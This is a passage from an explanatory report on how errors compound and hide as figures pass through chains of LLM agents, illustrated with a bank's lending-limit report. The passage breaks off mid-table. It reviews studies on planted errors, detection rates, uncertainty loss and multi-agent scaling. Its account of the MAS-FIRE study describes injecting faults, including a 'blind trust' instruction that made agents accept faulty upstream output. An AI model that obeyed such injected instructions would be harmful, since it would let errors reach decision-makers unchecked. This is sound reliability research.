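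Here c is the share of errors that the check catches, r is the chance of fixing a caught error, f is the share of correct steps that the check flags, and b is the share of those false alarms that lead someone to spoil a correct step. Suppose O'Reilly's check also flags 5% of correct steps and half of those false alarms do damage. Each agent's accuracy then falls from 98% to 97.35%, and the chain of ten is right 76% of the time instead of 82%. The check still catches nine errors out of ten, but correct steps so outnumber wrong ones that even a small rate of damage outweighs the repairs.

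Repair also has to come in time, because nobody can take back a decision that the board has already acted on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the model by allowing contaminated work to fail irreversibly. In its example, clean work has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and contaminated work has a 5% chance of failing. About 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% when contaminated work has a 25% chance of repair at each step. The parameters are invented, but the difference shows how much early repair can reduce irreversible failures.

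### Errors in 10,000 company filings

The assumption of independence is the hardest to test, because testing it requires many results from the same pipeline. Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026) provide some in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*. They had agents extract 25 fields from 10,000 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): 4,000 annual reports, 4,000 quarterly reports and 2,000 8-Ks, which are short notices of single events such as a change of chief executive. Ten fields were financial, such as revenue and total assets, eight concerned governance, such as board size, and seven concerned executive pay. Twelve annotators with accounting or investment qualifications established the correct answers, with help from machine-readable tags in the filings. A number counted as correct if it was within 2% of the annotators' figure.

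Kulkarni and Kulkarni compared four ways of organising the agents:

- **Sequential:** a fixed chain, in which each agent receives everything the earlier ones produced.
- **Parallel:** separate agents for finance, governance and pay, and another that merges their answers.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor that assigns the work and sends doubtful fields back for up to two more attempts.
- **Reflexive:** a verifier that checks formats, totals and support in the source text, followed by up to three rounds of correction.

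They ran each design with five models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate in all four, with these results:

| Design | Field-level F1 | All 25 fields right | Expected if errors were independent | Cost per filing | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.903 | 64.8% | 7.8% | $0.187 | 38.7 s |
| Parallel | 0.914 | 67.2% | 10.6% | $0.221 | 21.3 s |
| Hierarchical | 0.929 | 71.8% | 15.9% | $0.261 | 46.2 s |
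| Reflexive | 0.943 | 75.8% | 23.1% | $0.430 | 74.1 s |

F1 combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of expected values that the agents found. It only approximates accuracy per field. If an agent leaves some fields blank, F1 is higher than the share of fields the agent got right.

The expected figures, F1 raised to the power of 25, assume that errors are independent, and they are far too low. The sequential pipeline got every field right in 64.8% of filings, about eight times the expected rate. An average of about 2.4 fields per filing were wrong, but all the errors were in 35% of the filings, at about seven per faulty filing. Independent errors would have affected 92% of the filings, at two or three per faulty filing.

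This tests the chain formula only indirectly, because it compares fields in a document rather than stages in a pipeline. But it shows that multiplying average accuracies can give a badly wrong answer.

The clusters may arise partly because many errors are of types that can easily affect several fields at once. Kulkarni and Kulkarni examined 125 errors from each design by hand. In the sequential pipeline, 28.4% came from failing to connect figures in different tables, 18.2% from confusing annual and quarterly figures, and 14.7% from getting the unit or scale wrong, such as reading thousands as millions. An agent that mistakes a column of quarterly results for annual ones would get revenue, net income, cash flow and earnings per share all wrong.

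Errors also cluster if some filings are harder than others. Suppose the pipeline gets every field right in 65% of filings and makes independent errors in the rest, where it gets 72% of fields right. The averages would then look much like the real ones, even though no error caused another. The 8-Ks may well contribute to this clustering. They average 12 pages and rarely mention a chief executive's salary or the size of an audit committee. Kulkarni and Kulkarni do not explain how they scored fields missing from a filing, but if a blank counted as correct, many of the 8-Ks would have been easy.

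The reflexive design made fewer unit and scale errors than the sequential pipeline but more errors on ambiguous passages. Only 4.2% of its errors were of unit or scale, while 39.3% involved ambiguous passages, against 3.0% in the sequential pipeline. Its correction loop sometimes went back and forth between two readings and settled on the less likely one. Multiplying these shares by each design's overall error rate gives a rough estimate that unit and scale errors fell from 1.4% of fields in the sequential pipeline to 0.2% in the reflexive design, while errors on ambiguous passages rose from 0.3% to 2.2%.

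The reflexive design also cost 2.3 times as much as the sequential one. Under a heavy load of 100,000 filings a day on the same eight machines, time limits cut its correction rounds short and its F1 fell to 0.871, below the sequential pipeline's 0.886. Kulkarni and Kulkarni recommend a cheaper version of the hierarchical design, which reuses earlier results and gives easy fields to a weaker model. They claim it achieves 89% of the reflexive design's gain at 1.15 times the sequential cost, but their reported results, an F1 of 0.924 at $0.148 per filing, work out to 53% of the gain at 0.79 times the sequential cost. Because of this discrepancy, their other figures should be treated with some caution.

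### Where independence fails and where it holds

Newer models make clustered errors too. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems in November on 100 deliberately difficult synthetic documents. In one group of twelve documents, each with about 34 values, the systems had to work out totals under special conditions. GPT-6 Astra's F1 on this group was 89.3%. If its errors were independent, about 2% of documents that long would be perfect, but Astra got eight of the twelve completely right.

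A model can also have a higher average score but extract fewer documents perfectly. Over all 100 documents, Astra had an F1 of 96.3% and extracted 59 perfectly, while Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 93.1% and extracted 61 perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues generated the documents themselves, so they can say exactly how many values a single misreading would affect. One document is a report of investment holdings followed by several amendments, one of which replaces the original table. An extractor that misses the replacement can get 308 of 3,986 values wrong. In a broadcaster's report, overlooking a cap on a single row makes 21 of the 35 values wrong. Zhang and colleagues' company sells one of the extractors compared, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much errors cluster in its competitors' results.

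When errors cluster, more of a bank's reports are entirely correct than the average accuracy suggests, but the faulty ones contain many errors, which may be consistent with one another. For example, if agent 2 treats all pounds as euros, it understates every group with sterling loans, yet the group totals still add up to the grand total in the same report.

Errors do occur independently in some kinds of work. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add numbers of up to 100 digits. A typical slip was to carry a one when a column added up to 9, or to forget it when the column added up to 10. They selected problems with exactly 15 columns that added up to 9 or 10 and recorded how many of these the model got past before its first slip. For several models, the results were close to what would be expected if each such column had the same independent chance of a slip, in which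 case the chance of a correct answer follows p^n.

Another common mistake was misaligning the two numbers, which made most of the answer wrong at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer errors when it could run code, because it usually used a short program for the addition. The formula therefore seems to fit long runs of small, identical steps best, and ordinary code should be doing those steps in a reporting pipeline anyway.

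Reliability can also fall more slowly than p^n because some steps are much riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes this argument about tokens, the word fragments in a model's output, and treats only about 9% of them as critical. Similarly, if only 4 of the 20 stages in a chain of agents carry a real chance of error, at 5% each, the chain is right about 81% of the time, compared with 36% if all 20 did. In the bank example, the risky steps are probably reading the contracts, choosing the currency and matching the borrowers. Copying the total from one table to another adds little risk.

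### Totals and limits

A report on a bank's lending consists largely of totals, and errors in a total can cancel out. Suppose a bank adds up 100 loans and each amount is wrong by €1m. If each amount is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the total will typically be wrong by about €10m. This is the standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the number of loans (√100 × €1m). If all the errors are in the same direction, the total is wrong by €100m.

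The gap widens as the bank adds more loans. With 10,000 loans, the random errors give a standard deviation of €100m, while the one-directional errors add up to €10bn. Even a weak correlation between errors makes them cancel much less. If the correlation between any two of the 100 errors is 0.1, the standard deviation rises from €10m to €33m.

Agents are prone to errors in one direction because they apply the same instructions to every record. An agent that rounds loan amounts down to whole millions instead of to the nearest million removes about €0.5m per loan on average, or about €50m over 100 loans. An agent that treats pounds as euros understates every sterling loan while the pound is worth more than the euro. Averaging repeated runs of the same agent would not help if it made the same mistake each time.

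In the bank example, only one of the three loans is wrong, so no other error offsets it, and a 5.9% error in the total is enough to hide the breach.

The chance of a wrong conclusion falls quickly as the true total moves away from the limit. Suppose the reported total follows a bell curve centred on the true total, with a standard deviation of €10m. If the true total is €255m, the reported one will be at or below the €250m limit about 31% of the time, and the breach will go unnoticed. If the true total is €200m, fewer than one report in a million will show a false breach.

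### What a summary cannot give back

Suppose agent 1 passes on the three loans as 90, 100 and 50, in millions, and leaves out the currencies. Suppose also that, as far as anyone downstream knows, the second loan is equally likely to be in pounds or euros. Both possibilities produce the same three numbers, so an agent that sees only those numbers will be wrong half the time, however capable it is, though it can be right every time if it opens the contract. Always treating the loan as sterling wouldn't help, because across many such reports it would spoil as many correct totals as it repaired.

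A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this general. Let Y be the true answer, C the source material and M a summary that an agent writes using only C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The summary contains at most as much information about the answer as the source did, and further processing of the summary alone cannot add any.

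*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the theorem to agents that pass each other messages, and shows that the best possible use of a source leads to no more errors than the best possible use of a summary of it. Someone who has the source could always write the same summary and do exactly what the downstream agent does with it, and they would be right just as often.

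The limit applies only to an agent that has nothing but the summary. Agent 2 may be able to repair the error if it has a second source of information, for example if it can query the loan database or look up that the London office lends only in sterling.

The theorem also describes the best possible performance, which real models do not reach. A model given thousands of pages of contracts may overlook the one line it needs, and a good summary might have helped. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this. According to *PACE* (2026), the limit favours a single agent in practice only if the team gets no more total reasoning than the single agent, and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its input gets longer. A bank with a large loan book may not meet either condition.

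*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much agents lose when they write summaries from earlier summaries. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Agents almost always failed if they knew nothing about the rules and almost always succeeded with a 300-character explanation. Liu then compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain left the next a note of up to 300 characters, based on its own round and the previous note. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

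Liu then let each writer consult the complete record of earlier rounds, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games with the largest losses, access to the record recovered 70% to 82% of what the chain had lost. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries, not from the length limit. Telling the writers to include evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

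The agents in Liu's games had to work out the rules over several rounds, whereas the currency of a loan is in the contract from the start. A single careful handoff could preserve it, so the losses in a reporting pipeline may be smaller than in the games. But if agent 1 leaves the currency out, later agents can recover it reliably only if the pipeline gives them access to the contract or another record that shows it.

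## What happens to a wrong figure as later agents reuse it?

When agent 2 in the bank example enters the £100m loan as €100m, the mistake is easy to find, because anyone who compares its table with the contract sees the same number with a different currency. Agent 3 then adds up the loans and reports the total as 24.0% of Tier 1 capital, without showing the sterling loan separately. Agent 4 might then leave out the percentage, because the board mainly wants to know whether there is a breach, and write only that lending to the group is within the limit.

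| Stage | Output | What a person needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | Second subsidiary: €100m | One contract and the exchange rate |
| Agent 3 | Group exposure: 24.0% of Tier 1 capital | Three contracts, the exchange rate, the ownership records and the capital figure |
| Agent 4 | "Within the limit" | All of those records, and the rule that sets the limit |

Agent 4's sentence contains no number, so a program that compares the numbers in a report with a database cannot check it. The sentence would also read the same at 3% as at 24.9%, so the board cannot see how close the bank is to the limit. If the bank then lends the group another €10m, its records will show exactly 25.0%, which the rule allows, but the true exposure will be €265m, or 26.5%.

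### An experiment with 346 planted errors

Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar followed errors through a similar chain in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Their four agents all ran on GPT-4o mini. A Researcher took figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, and a Writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose. A Reviewer then checked that the prose was internally consistent, without seeing the filings. The tasks came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings with expert answers. Singh and Pawar used the 140 that produced numbers they could alter.

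After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three of its numbers per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Singh and Pawar then searched each agent's output for the errors using GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings and looked for suspicious claims, and a number-matching program, which compared the text with the correct answers and the Researcher's original figures.

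| Text searched | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by number matching | Errors found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final text, both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7%. Detection fell most between the Researcher and the Analyst, where raw figures became growth rates and ratios. It hardly changed between the Writer and the Reviewer, because the Reviewer mostly edited.

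Singh and Pawar describe four states that an error passes through: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. In their example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2bn instead of $63.1bn. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%. The Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, which makes the error more convincing, and the Reviewer approves the text as sound.

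The paper calls the loss of detectability nearly irreversible, but its detailed results are less clear-cut. The two methods found 70.5% of the errors at every stage and 10.7% only in the Researcher's text. Some errors also became detectable again. Of the 81 that the paper lists as missed in the Writer's text, the methods found 13 in the Reviewer's.

Singh and Pawar report how many planted errors GPT-4o flagged, but not how many correct figures it also flagged. This limits what the detection rates show, because a judge that flags half the errors is of little use if it also flags half the correct figures.

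The other weakness is that some of the 82 missed errors may no longer have been in the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with another model and no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report, and the rest had dropped out as agents rewrote the text. They do not give a survival rate for the first pipeline, so the share of errors that survived undetected may be below 23.7%. However, they appear to count an error as surviving only if the planted number itself remains, which would miss a case like the bank's, where the number has gone but a false conclusion remains.

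### Why the escape rates do not multiply to 23.7%

In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and put a number-matching check at every handoff. The checks flagged 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. The paper gives the remainders, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, as the rates at which errors escape.

Singh and Pawar treat the three rates as the steps of a Markov process, in which an error's chance of moving to the next state depends only on its present state. They multiply them to predict how many errors will survive:

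0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

They compare this with the 16.2% of errors that remained in the final report of the pipeline with checks. They attribute the gap to errors that the checks missed because an agent had rounded, reformatted or converted the number. The 23.7% comes from the pipeline without handoff checks and counts errors that both search methods missed, so it is a different quantity.

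The multiplication is also doubtful because it assumes that, of the errors that escaped the first check, 48.3% also escaped the second. The widths of the confidence intervals show that each rate is instead a share of all 346 errors. At least one check flagged 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped all three, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. The second and third checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already found. About 94% of the errors that escaped the first check also escaped the other two (23.1 ÷ 24.6).

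The 89.3% figure also makes prose look harder to check than it was. The early checks passed corrections downstream, so only about a quarter of the planted errors were still in the Writer's text when the third check ran. Assuming every error it flagged was still in the text, the third check caught about 43% of those that remained. The same calculation gives 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Errors were still hardest to catch in prose, but the catch rate fell later and less steeply than the published rates suggest.

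### Would a stronger model notice?

Singh and Pawar tested four other models as judges, but only on the Researcher's text, where the errors were still raw numbers. The best, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, found 87.0% of the errors. They project that it would find 60% to 65% in the final text, assuming its detection rate would decline along the chain much as GPT-4o's did. For example, multiplying 87.0% by GPT-4o's ratio of 50.9 to 72.0 gives 61.5%. A stronger model's rate might decline more slowly, since the model may be better at working backwards from a growth rate to the figures behind it.

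Newer models would probably also find more of the errors in the Researcher's text, but some errors can't be detected without the source. Without the contract, for example, a loan of €100m is just as plausible as one of €115m. The four additional judges found between 71% and 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A profit margin that is ten points too high often looks odd, but a large company's costs can easily be overstated by 15% and still look plausible.

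### Why later agents accept what they receive

Language models tend to use any relevant text they receive, even without being told to trust it. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions along with a short passage presented as extra information. False passages relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it by 6 points at most, so the larger drops were not due to the added text alone.

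The models in that experiment could sometimes have answered correctly from their own knowledge. Agent 3 has no knowledge of its own about a loan to a subsidiary, so it has even less basis for questioning the figure. *AgentAsk* (2025), which proposes that agents ask each other questions at handoffs, lists a fluently worded unit mistake among the errors that later agents reuse without checking.

Instructions can make agents more trusting. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems. For one type, called blind trust, they told agents to accept another agent's output as true, and that output contained errors. MetaGPT, which writes software in a fixed sequence of steps, then solved none of the tasks it could normally solve. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that normally sends wrong answers back for correction.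 It still solved 70.6% of the tasks it could normally solve with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 obeyed the instruction and DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it.

The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, so this does not show that agents trust each other blindly by default. When they planted false statements in MetaGPT without that instruction, GPT-5 completed more of the tasks than DeepSeek-V3 (45.3% against 23.3%). But ordinary instructions can have a similar effect. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the Analyst had to calculate "using only" the Researcher's output. That is a sensible way to stop an agent from inventing data, but it also discourages the agent from questioning the data it gets.

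An easy remedy is to tell agents that their input may be wrong. In Becker and colleagues' tests, three agents debated an answer and then voted. A one-sentence warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy, with no significant loss when the passages were true. A warning may help agent 3 less, because the agent would not know which of the three loans to doubt.

### Without the source, suspicion is not enough

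In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong value in the first stage of a four-stage pipeline and varied what later stages could see. The stages extracted the numbers from an arithmetic word problem, set up the calculation, computed the answer and formatted it. On three of four models, when each stage saw only the previous stage's output, the pipeline kept 23% to 37% of the accuracy it had without the error. When every later stage could also see the original problem, it kept 69% to 71%. The fourth model solved so few problems even without the error that the planted value made no detectable difference.

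To rule out longer prompts as the cause of the benefit, Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks. The benefit disappeared when all the words were blank and returned gradually as more became visible. They also added an inspector to look for mistakes, but on two of the models it changed no answers when it could not see the problem. Singh and Pawar's Reviewer had the same limitation because it never saw the filings.

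Bu and colleagues tested small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, using word problems much shorter than a loan contract. Larger models might notice more inconsistencies on their own, but they might also overlook the relevant line in a long contract.

Agents also fail to notice that something is missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, for example by delaying them, losing them or removing part of their content. Among failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure, but the share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. Work usually stops when a message never arrives, but an agent can continue with half a message. Similarly, if agent 1 misses the third contract, agent 2 receives a valid table with two loans and has no reason to expect a third.

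Agents succeeded much more often when they had another route to the same evidence. Under these faults, the task success rate was 53.0% in the design that often provided such a route, compared with 3.3% in a simple sequence.

### How doubt disappears at a handoff

An agent may be unsure of a figure without the next agent knowing. Suppose the scan of the sterling contract is blurred, and agent 1 considers pounds only slightly more likely than euros. The table has one field for the currency, so agent 1 enters "GBP", just as it would if the scan were clear. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a shaky decision arrives in a tidy format and later agents trust it too much.

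Measuring the last agent's confidence does not solve this. In *Lost in Communication* (2026), Emde and colleagues had one agent answer a question and a second agent relay the answer. They applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three models on tasks involving factual recall, estimation and tool use. The two agents' uncertainty was only weakly correlated, even when the content of the relayed answer was fixed. Emde and colleagues call this "vanishing uncertainty".

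The weak correlation makes sense because the standard measures capture a model's confidence in its own output. An agent that copies "24.0%" from its input can have very high confidence that the copy is correct, even if the number itself is wrong. If a bank attached a confidence score to agent 4's paragraph, the score could be high even though agent 1's choice of currency was close to a guess.

Prose can preserve doubt better than a single field, but agents alter it as they summarise. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports five studies in which texts passed through chains of AI systems. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty drifted towards the same moderate confidence, so a firm warning could become milder and a guess could become more definite. In the bank example, "the exchange rate is a month old and the total may be up to €5m too high" might become "based on recent exchange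 rates". The board would then not know that the breach is uncertain.

Shi and colleagues found that, for every model they tested, later agents were less overconfident when they received a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty. They argue that a single score is too crude because it leaves out why a figure is doubtful and what the next agent should do about it. They would instead pass on part of the model's internal state, the numbers it computes before it chooses its words. That may help another model, but an auditor cannot read it. For a bank, a plain note such as "currency unclear on page 3" is probably more useful, provided later agents have to keep it.

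### Models that build on their own mistakes

Researchers first saw this kind of snowballing within a single model's answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer, followed by a false claim supporting it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had often supported an earlier answer with claims they could identify as false.

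Later results are mixed. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim that followed an unsupported one was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. Part of this pattern arises because a model that knows nothing about a topic gets many claims wrong. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio still rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest.

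These ratios measure how strongly errors cluster, not how common they are, so a larger model could have a higher ratio and still make fewer mistakes. The models were also small by current standards. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, planted mistakes did not affect later turns when the models reasoned at length before answering.

A separate agent should be a better critic because it has no earlier answer of its own to stay consistent with. The 2023 result supports this, since the models identified most of their mistakes when asked about them afresh. But they could assess those claims using what they had learned in training, which would not include the currency in a bank's contract.

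### Are planted errors like real ones?

Most of these experiments planted their errors, and real ones may behave differently. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) argues that financial agents tend to make mechanical slips, such as reading the neighbouring column of a table or confusing millions with billions, and seldom invent events such as a fictitious acquisition. Agand built a detector for such slips but does not report how common they are. The errors that Yang and colleagues classified in failed financial tasks are consistent with this account. Of the first errors, 87.7% concerned data rather than formulas, arithmetic or logic, and common causes were picking the wrong table entry and mixing up reporting periods.

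Like these slips, Singh and Pawar's planted errors are wrong numbers rather than invented stories. But the planted errors were large, and Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they did not test errors below 5%. The skipped conversion understates the sterling loan by 13%, the group total by 5.9% and the final ratio by 1.5 percentage points, all smaller than the smallest change the study planted in an amount or a percentage.

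Random changes are also easier to notice than a consistent misreading. If a program raises a company's revenue by 30% and leaves its profit alone, the profit margin may look wrong. If an agent reads last year's column by mistake, the revenue, profit and margin all come from the same year and agree with one another. A later agent that uses the same model might also repeat the misreading if it checked the filing, but it would have no particular tendency to repeat a random change. The study therefore probably overestimates how many real errors a judge without the source would find.

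The experiment did not test omissions, because the program could only alter existing numbers. Omissions made up about a fifth of the first errors in Yang and colleagues' sample. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' test of removing part of a message, where 76.2% of failures gave no immediate signal. This suggests that omissions are at least as hard to notice as wrong values.

Singh and Pawar planted about 2.5 errors per report, so the 23.7% is a share of planted errors and does not show how many real reports would contain a hidden error. Errors that arise naturally may even become rarer along a chain, as Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade*, although every agent in their chains could still see the original prompt.

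## Do additional agents add errors or remove them?

Each agent added to a pipeline can introduce new errors or correct earlier ones. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on which effect is larger, and their results seem to conflict. One is best known for the claim that teams of agents can amplify errors 17-fold. In another, chains of three agents ended with fewer unsupported claims than they started with.

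### What the factor of 17.2 measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. The nine models are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks cover financial research, web browsing, office tasks, programming, command-line work and crafting objects in Minecraft. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent, so it could not score higher just by doing more reasoning.

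The researchers tested four kinds of team. Independent agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centrally coordinated team, an orchestrator hands out the work and cross-checks the results. Decentralised agents debate one another, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents.

| Design | Amplification factor | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
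|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centrally coordinated | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The amplification factor estimates how much extra computation results from coordination failures. Kim and colleagues derived it from execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. It can't be a ratio of wrong final answers, because the single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks and no team can fail 17 times as many. The last column gives that ratio, calculated from the success rates. Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other teams failed about as often as a single agent did. Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

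The misunderstanding probably comes from Google's own announcement, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper with 180 configurations. In that post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) defined error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The revised paper distinguishes the two measures, but in one place it still describes the 17.2 figure as mistakes cascading to the final output.

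Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts success from 19 terms, such as the number of tools, the single agent's score and the amplification factor. The amplification factor had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658), meaning that a relationship at least this strong would turn up about two times in three if the factor had no effect. It was significant only in combination with the single agent's score (p = 0.022). The test was weak because the factor and the model's other measures of coordination each have only five values, one per design. The result gives a bank no reason to use 17.2 as an estimate of risk, though it doesn't show that error propagation is harmless.

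### When teams helped and when they didn't

The results varied far more between tasks than between designs. On Finance-Agent, a set of 50 questions for entry-level analysts, single agents scored 34.9% on average and centrally coordinated teams 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Independent agents scored 57% higher than single agents, despite their factor of 17.2. That gain of about 20 percentage points came without any cross-checking, and central coordination added another 8, so most of the improvement probably came from dividing up the research. In the traces, a single agent looked at news and company filings one after the other and in little depth, while a team gave each kind of source to a different agent.

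Tran and Kiela also equalised the reasoning budget, but found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. They think many reported advantages of teams come from extra computation that nobody counted. Finance-Agent is probably the kind of exception they allow for, because a single agent may make poor use of so many filings.

On the Minecraft task, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while every kind of team did worse, with success rates from 17.0% to 34.6%. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. One centrally coordinated team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent was needed. Messages between agents used up budget that the single agent could use for the task. This loss is better evidence of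 coordination overhead than of errors passing from one agent to another, and a bank could avoid part of it by paying for more computation.

Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on Finance-Agent. Independent agents made 4.6% more than single agents. Yet the centrally coordinated teams solved no more tasks overall than single agents. A team can fail without making any factual errors, for example by running out of steps.

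Cross-checking also reduced some kinds of error more than others. Central coordination cut the rate of omitted context from 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%. The rate of numerical drift, Kim and colleagues' term for errors that include accumulated mistakes in rounding and unit conversion, fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%, and rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams. An orchestrator might therefore be more likely to catch a missing loan than an unconverted currency.

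### Three agents rewriting an answer

Jamshidi and colleagues used chains of two or three agents, which are closer to a reporting pipeline. The agents wrote on ten topics, including DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written. A program split the answers into single claims and scored each one from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using a list of reference facts and a language model as judge. In 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Accuracy, which they measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

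Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It was right, and the next agent spoiled or removed it | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in another way | 1.6% |

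Corrections were almost five times as common as cases where an error got worse, but deletions also improved the score, because it is an average over the remaining claims. If an answer contains ten claims, three of them unsupported, and the next agent deletes two unsupported claims and a correct one, the unsupported share falls from 30% to 14%, but the reader loses a correct fact. In the bank example, an agent could improve such a score by leaving out a loan it was unsure about.

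The order of the models may also explain part of the improvement. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's average score, for instance, matches the average for third agents to six decimal places. The score could have fallen simply because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

A further test with all six possible orders helps to separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, so its claims were better supported when it could build on two earlier drafts. This improvement accounts for a little over half of the difference between 0.418 and the scores of the chains ending with LLaMA. Accuracy was almost the same whether GPT-5.3 wrote first or last. The chain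 does seem to have removed errors, though fewer than the headline figures suggest.

A single agent with retrieved documents had more unsupported claims (0.352) than the three-agent chain, but the highest accuracy of all the methods (0.815). Jamshidi and colleagues give different figures for this method in another table (0.333 and 0.798), so small differences between methods mean little, but its accuracy is higher than the chain's in both tables. If a bank cares most about correct facts, giving one agent the documents may improve accuracy more than adding two agents without them.

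### Repair and harm in a three-stage chain

Few studies have measured repair and harm rates for agents with different roles. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures them in a pipeline where a planner proposes an answer, an executor works out its own, and a critic reviews the result. All three see the question, and the executor and critic also see the earlier answers. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the roles in eight combinations and gave them 673 multiple-choice questions from AGIEval (school and university entrance exams), PythonIO (programming) and LogiQA (logic).

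Barrak emphasises the benefit of a structured handoff, in which agents have clear roles and pass on answers in a consistent format. A chain of three Claude agents got 61.4% of the programming questions right with a simple handoff and 97.6% with a structured one. But most of that gain was already present after the first stage, before any handoff. The next table shows the share of correct answers when one model worked alone and when it filled all three roles in the structured chain. The middle column is calculated from each model's error rate as planner, averaged over all the chains in which it had that role.

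| Model and test | Alone | After the first stage | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
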